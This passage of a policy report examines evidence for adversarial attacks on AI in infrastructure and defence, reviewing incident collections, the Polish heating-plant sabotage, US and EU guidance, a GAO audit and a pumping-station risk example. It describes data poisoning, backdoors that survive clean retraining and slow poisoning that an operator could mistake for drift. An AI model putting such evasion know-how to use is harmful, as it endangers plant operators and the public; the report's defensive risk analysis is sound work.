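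A keyword search can miss incidents described in other words, and this search is now four years old. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a preprint about network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a detector. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it does not independently confirm their finding.

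Raff and colleagues drew mainly on MITRE ATLAS and added some well-known papers. They left out cases that lacked a detailed account or relied only on human effort, such as the Tay chatbot. Eight cases remained, including a hat that confuses face recognition, a copied translation model and the attack on Proofpoint's spam filter. None involved a power grid, water plant, vehicle, hospital or armed force, and several were demonstrations by researchers.

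The clearest crime among the eight targeted a government office in China that used face recognition to approve invoices. Fraudsters attacked the system by combining stolen photographs with deepfakes, AI-generated moving images of a person's face, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues point out that fingerprints or registration in person would have made the fraud much harder.

Some evidence also comes from outside the collections. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners reported both poisoning and evasion, though the numbers were low and self-reported.

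### Attacks that nobody notices

A successful evasion attack triggers no alarm, and a hidden backdoor may look like an ordinary fault. Operators can also easily mistake an attack for human error. At the smaller Polish heating plant, maintenance was under way on the day of the sabotage, so the operator blamed the contractor's engineers and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. If the plant had been the only target, the sabotage might have been recorded as a contractor's mistake.

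Evidence of an attack can also disappear. The attackers ruined the controller they had come through, and the plant's staff erased the logs on other controllers by resetting them to get the turbine running. Investigators needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened, even though the attackers had used ordinary logins. Readings falsified only slightly would be harder to find, especially if nobody had kept the detector's original inputs.

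This makes some undetected attacks plausible, but it explains a total absence of cases less well. If an attacker drains a tank and hides this from the anomaly detector, the tank is still empty. People would notice the damage and could investigate it, even if they first blamed a broken valve. An enemy drone that fails to recognise a truck leaves no such trace, so a lack of reported cases is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred in defence than in infrastructure.

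The other reply is that arguments about cost apply better to criminals than to states. Berlin's reasoning treats cybercrime as a business, but a government preparing for war may spend years on an attack that never earns money, and may hold it back until the war begins.

The attacks in Poland offer a partial test of this. They were purely destructive, with no ransom demand, and CERT Polska linked their infrastructure to a group that security companies call Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. ITPro reports that the attackers are believed to be backed by the Russian government. The large heating plant showed signs of intruders from March 2025, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people. The attackers did not need to make a profit but still used default passwords, presumably because these worked.

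That is one campaign, outside open war, against sites with poor basic security. If operators change their passwords and require two-factor authentication, attackers will have fewer easy ways in. Raff and colleagues expect that if a target improves only its conventional security, attacking its models will eventually become an adversary's least costly option. They therefore advise companies to include model robustness in their long-term plans even if they do not need it now.

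## What governments say about the threat, and on what evidence

Governments advise operators to protect their AI now, although the public incident collections contain no confirmed attack on AI in infrastructure or defence. An experiment is enough to support an official warning that such an attack is possible. To warn that one is likely, an agency must also judge whether anyone has the motive and access to try it. To warn that attacks are already happening, it needs evidence of at least one incident.

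In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, issued guidelines for infrastructure owners. MeriTalk reported that they cover all three of CISA's risk categories. The law firm Hogan Lovells lists evasion and model extraction among the attacks on AI in the guidelines. In November DHS added a framework of roles and responsibilities, which Morrison Foerster (2025), another law firm, describes as voluntary and developed with industry leaders.

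Agencies from several countries then issued joint advice. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies, covers training data. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from nine agencies in seven countries, covers AI at sites such as power stations and waterworks.

In October 2026, NSA then published *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, zero trust means assuming an intruder may already be inside the network and therefore continuously checking users, devices and communications.

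The table sorts the main claims in these documents. It also includes Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which sets security duties, and the published summary of NATO's 2021 AI strategy.

| Document | Claim, in brief | Possible, likely or happening? | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS guidelines, April 2024 | Attackers may manipulate AI that supports infrastructure | Possible | CISA's analysis of sector risk assessments, and existing policy |
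| DHS framework, November 2024 | AI can expose infrastructure to attack or failure | Possible | Work with industry leaders |
| NSA, data security, May 2025 | Even attackers with few resources can poison web data | Possible, and cheap | One 2023 preprint |
| CISA, AI in OT, December 2025 | Attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software | Possible | None |
| CISA, AI in OT, December 2025 | AI-enabled attacks on OT will increase | Likely, with AI as the tool | None |
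| NSA, OT in defence, October 2026 | Adding AI to OT creates new attack surfaces | Possible | None in press accounts |
| NSA, OT in defence, October 2026 | Adversaries use AI to speed up their attacks | Happening, with AI as the tool | None in press accounts |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI must withstand poisoning and adversarial examples | Possible, by implication | None, since it is a legal duty |
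| NATO strategy summary, 2021 | Hostile actors will probably try to exploit flaws in allies' AI | Likely | None |

### One study behind the poisoning warning

The best-supported claim in the table is that outsiders could cheaply poison data from the web. The NSA and its partners took it from a preprint by Carlini and colleagues on expired web domains and Wikipedia snapshots. The study has since passed peer review, and it appears to be the only poisoning experiment among the 34 works the agencies cite.

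The agencies write that roughly $1,000 can often buy enough control of a dataset for effective poisoning, and that $60 is sometimes enough. "Effective" fairly describes what Carlini and colleagues achieved for image models, but the prices are less informative about language models, whose training text usually comes as stored copies.

The agencies are less careful in describing the evidence on Wikipedia. They write that industry analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of it, but this figure was an estimate for the English edition, and the researchers made no edits to test it.

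Later research has also weakened the case for one of the agencies' recommendations. When there are few poisoned examples, they advise developers to add clean training data until it outnumbers them and the model "forgets" them. They cite a website run by OWASP, a software security organisation. The advice may still help against false statements, but experiments by Souly and colleagues later in 2025 suggest that it offers little protection against a backdoor with a secret trigger.

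Another of the agencies' suggestions could mislead a plant operator. They advise that a slow decline in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift, the natural change in data over time, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. An attacker who poisoned a pumping station's detector a little at each retraining would also cause a slow decline, which an operator following this advice would probably blame on wear in the pump.

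### Ten risks without probabilities

CISA and its partners define the risk of AI in operational technology as the probability of a harmful event combined with the size of its consequences. They list ten risks, including poor data, false alarms and dependence on AI, and describe the effects of each and ways to reduce it, but they give no probabilities. Only one of the ten is mainly about attacks. There they write that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software, and they give prompt injection as an example of an attack specific to AI.

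The agencies use their most confident wording about reliability. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because the models can invent plausible falsehoods, a reason that applies even without an attack.

The document is more useful on where each kind of AI runs. It says predictive models typically run close to the equipment, in controllers and the systems that supervise them, while language models typically run on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the plant. At most sites, then, evasion and poisoning would threaten a pump's anomaly detector, and prompt injection would threaten an AI assistant in the office.

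The agencies illustrate their advice with a fictional company that wants to use AI to predict generator failures. The only risk they list for this project is that the company might replace equipment too early. An attacker who falsified the sensor readings could cause the opposite error, where the model predicts no failure before the generator breaks down. The company's security requirements include protecting the data and logging changes to it, which would help against tampering with stored data but not against a sensor that sends false readings.

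The reference list contains three works: a blog post about network layers, a presentation on a safety standard and a web page about language-model settings. None is about attacks on AI, though the agencies do refer readers to other sources on such attacks, including the MITRE ATLAS catalogue and NSA's data sheet. The agencies may also have intelligence they cannot publish, but they do not mention any.

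### AI in the attacker's hands

Most government claims about current threats concern attackers who use AI. According to ExecutiveGov, NSA said in its October 2026 advice that organisations that add AI to OT create new attack surfaces, and that adversaries use AI to automate reconnaissance and find ways to exploit flaws faster. ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale* also reports NSA's warning that states and politically motivated hackers are targeting water and power.

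These three points, even taken together, do not show that foreign states are attacking the AI in waterworks. States could be targeting waterworks that use no AI, whether or not the states use AI tools themselves.

The most concrete example is an advisory that NSA and other agencies issued in August 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026), the advisory describes attackers who used AI-generated scripts to gather information about Siemens S7 programmable logic controllers and disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers targeted industrial controllers in the field rather than an AI model. In a press release on 3 September, NSA (2026) wrote that adversaries increasingly use AI to exploit poor security, making such intrusions faster and larger. It recommends ordinary remedies, such as installing security updates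 and using multi-factor authentication.

Industry groups use similar language. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* (November 2026) calls AI-enabled threats to OT "no longer hypothetical". Its examples are attackers who use AI to find weaknesses and compromise devices. The report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity, so it is good evidence of practitioners' concerns but weaker evidence of how often attacks occur.

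A change in official US terminology may add to the confusion. Under an executive order of 29 September 2026, US agencies are to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technologies. The October advice to organisations from NSA (2026) on managing "super intelligence" incidents therefore covers incidents involving AI in general, not only systems more capable than people.

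### A legal duty in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires protection against attacks but does not forecast them. Under Article 15, providers must design high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

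High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. However, the Act's introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Article 15 might therefore cover a model that decides when to shut down an overheating pump, but not a detector sold only to spot falsified readings. Most published attacks on grid and water AI target such detectors. Article 15 also does not apply directly to AI in cars, which comes under separate vehicle rules, and the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

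Article 15 requires measures that suit the risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A provider deciding how much protection is enough therefore needs some estimate of how likely harm is, even though lawmakers can reasonably require a safeguard, such as a fire exit, without showing that anyone will need it.

### What the auditors found

US agencies had to estimate AI risks for whole sectors of the economy. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave nine agencies 90 days to assess AI risks in the sectors they oversee. They produced 17 assessments, one for each of 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure. GAO checked them against six activities drawn from federal guidance:

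| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 did it partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | – |
| Identify threats, weaknesses, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 did it partly, 1 not at all |
| Measure the level of risk from likelihood and harm | 0 | All 17 fell short |
| Identify safeguards | 16 | 1 did not |
| Match safeguards to risks | 0 | 7 did it partly, 10 not at all |

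Only one assessment gave likelihoods. GAO does not name the sector that assessment covers, because the assessments may contain sensitive information.

Most assessments therefore listed dangers and safeguards with little to connect the two. One said that several strategies existed to keep networks reliable but did not explain what they were. Another proposed safeguards against attacks that use AI but did not link those safeguards to particular risks.

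These gaps also affect the April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners, which DHS based partly on CISA's analysis of the same 17 assessments. DHS could draw on the agencies' knowledge of how their sectors use AI, including more than 150 beneficial uses, but not on any general estimate of how likely an attack was.

### Two risks at a pumping station

Without likelihoods, we can't tell whether an attack that could cause great damage is a bigger risk than an ordinary fault. In an invented example, a saboteur could fool a pumping station's anomaly detector and wreck its main pumps, causing $50 million in damage. The same detector could also miss a worn bearing because nobody retrained it after a repair, and that failure would cost $200,000.

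| | Hidden sabotage | Outdated detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $50 million | $200,000 |
| Chance in any one year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Expected loss per year | $5,000 | $20,000 |

The outdated detector is so much more likely to cause harm that its expected loss is four times that of sabotage, even though sabotage would do 250 times as much damage. An assessment that considered only harm would put sabotage far ahead. Suppose the operator can afford one safeguard, at $15,000 a year, and either one would eliminate the risk it addresses. Keeping the detector up to date would save $5,000 a year more than it cost, while preventing sabotage would cost $10,000 a year more than it saved.

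The ranking changes if the chance of sabotage rises above 1 in 2,500 a year, because the expected loss from sabotage then exceeds $20,000. That chance has two parts:

chance of sabotage = chance that someone tries × chance that the attempt works

If half of all attempts would work, the ranking changes once the chance of an attempt exceeds 1 in 1,250. Experiments on water detectors can help estimate how often an attempt would work, but an agency has to judge the chance of an attempt from intelligence about attackers, past incidents and how easily outsiders can reach the system.

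A government might reasonably spend more than the expected loss to avoid a rare disaster that would leave a town without water, especially if the operator could not recover from it. It would still need a rough estimate of the likelihood to decide how much more to spend.

### Why the agencies fell short

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. Most also had trouble finding out how their sectors used AI, because those uses were changing quickly. David Hinchman, a GAO director who worked on the audit, told MeriTalk that agencies had little historical data about AI risks to infrastructure and were "just starting to keep those records".

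DHS's instructions also partly explain the missing figures. DHS supplied a template only after the 90 days had begun, and the template did not ask for likelihoods, levels of risk or a match between safeguards and risks. Most agencies followed it. The missing figures therefore do not show that each agency tried to estimate likelihood and failed.

DHS improved the template in August 2024, asking agencies to match safeguards to particular uses of AI and to express risks as percentages or rankings, but GAO found that it still did not fully cover likelihood. CISA officials acknowledged the same gap in the November 2024 framework, which covered the impact of AI risks but not their likelihood. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fill the gaps and promised new guidance by 31 March 2025.

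### After the order's repeal

The agencies' next assessments were due by the end of January 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which required them, on 20 January. DHS had said in December that its August template would help agencies finish the second round on time. It is unclear whether they did, and GAO's later update on its recommendation does not mention a second round.

That update lists the recommendation as still open in February 2026. DHS told GAO that a presidential order of March 2025 had paused President Biden's April 2024 memorandum on how agencies should protect critical infrastructure, pending a review of federal infrastructure policy. DHS did not expect final guidance from the review until June 2026, and would then need more time to put it into practice. It now expects to carry out the recommendation by 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised.

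Over the same period, NSA, CISA and their partners issued the joint advice on data security and on AI in operational technology (OT). The government has therefore continued to warn operators about attacks on AI while postponing guidance on estimating their likelihood.

### Warning before the evidence is in

The agencies have good reasons not to wait for incident data. CISA officials told GAO that historical data were limited and might remain so, because the technology was still new. If governments waited until they had enough incidents to calculate a rate, the first victims would get no warning. Some attacks might also be mistaken for ordinary faults and not be recorded as attacks. GAO had earlier written that AI was changing too fast for the government to be merely reactive.

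Early advice can also influence designs while they are still easy to change. According to the assessments, most sectors had adopted AI mainly for tasks that were already partly automated and expected to use it for more complex ones later. Planning a manual fallback for a new AI controller is far easier than adding one after staff have forgotten how to run pumps by hand.

Many of the recommended measures would be useful even if nobody ever attacked a model. CISA and its partners advise operators to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access to that network. This would prevent the model from sending commands to a pump, whether an attacker had taken it over or it had made a mistake. The agencies also tell operators to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI.

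Critics of unranked warnings worry about measures that help only against attacks on AI. Adversarial training can multiply computing costs, and signing every revision of a dataset and requiring certification from model suppliers, as NSA recommends, take staff time. A small utility that paid for these measures but left factory passwords on its controllers would remain open to the kind of attack that Polish energy sites suffered in December 2025. GAO's audit supports part of this criticism, since it found that agencies could not fully match safeguards to risks, partly because they had not evaluated the level of risk. But GAO does not report that anyone has wasted money as a result, and public figures on what operators spend to protect AI models are lacking.

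Some official advice already sets priorities among security activities without ranking the threats. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA's October 2026 document lists 84 activities and identifies 26 of them as high-impact steps that organisations can take now. Operators can use this to decide where to start. It works well for general security, but it does not help them decide whether to protect an AI model before or after the other work.

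A rough range can be enough for that decision. Suppose experts could say only that the chance of sabotage at the pumping station was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000 a year. The expected loss would be between $500 and $10,000. Even the top of that range is below the $20,000 for the outdated detector, so the operator could deal with the detector first. If the range extended above 1 in 2,500, the experts could not say which to deal with first, but they would know to investigate the chance of an attempt.
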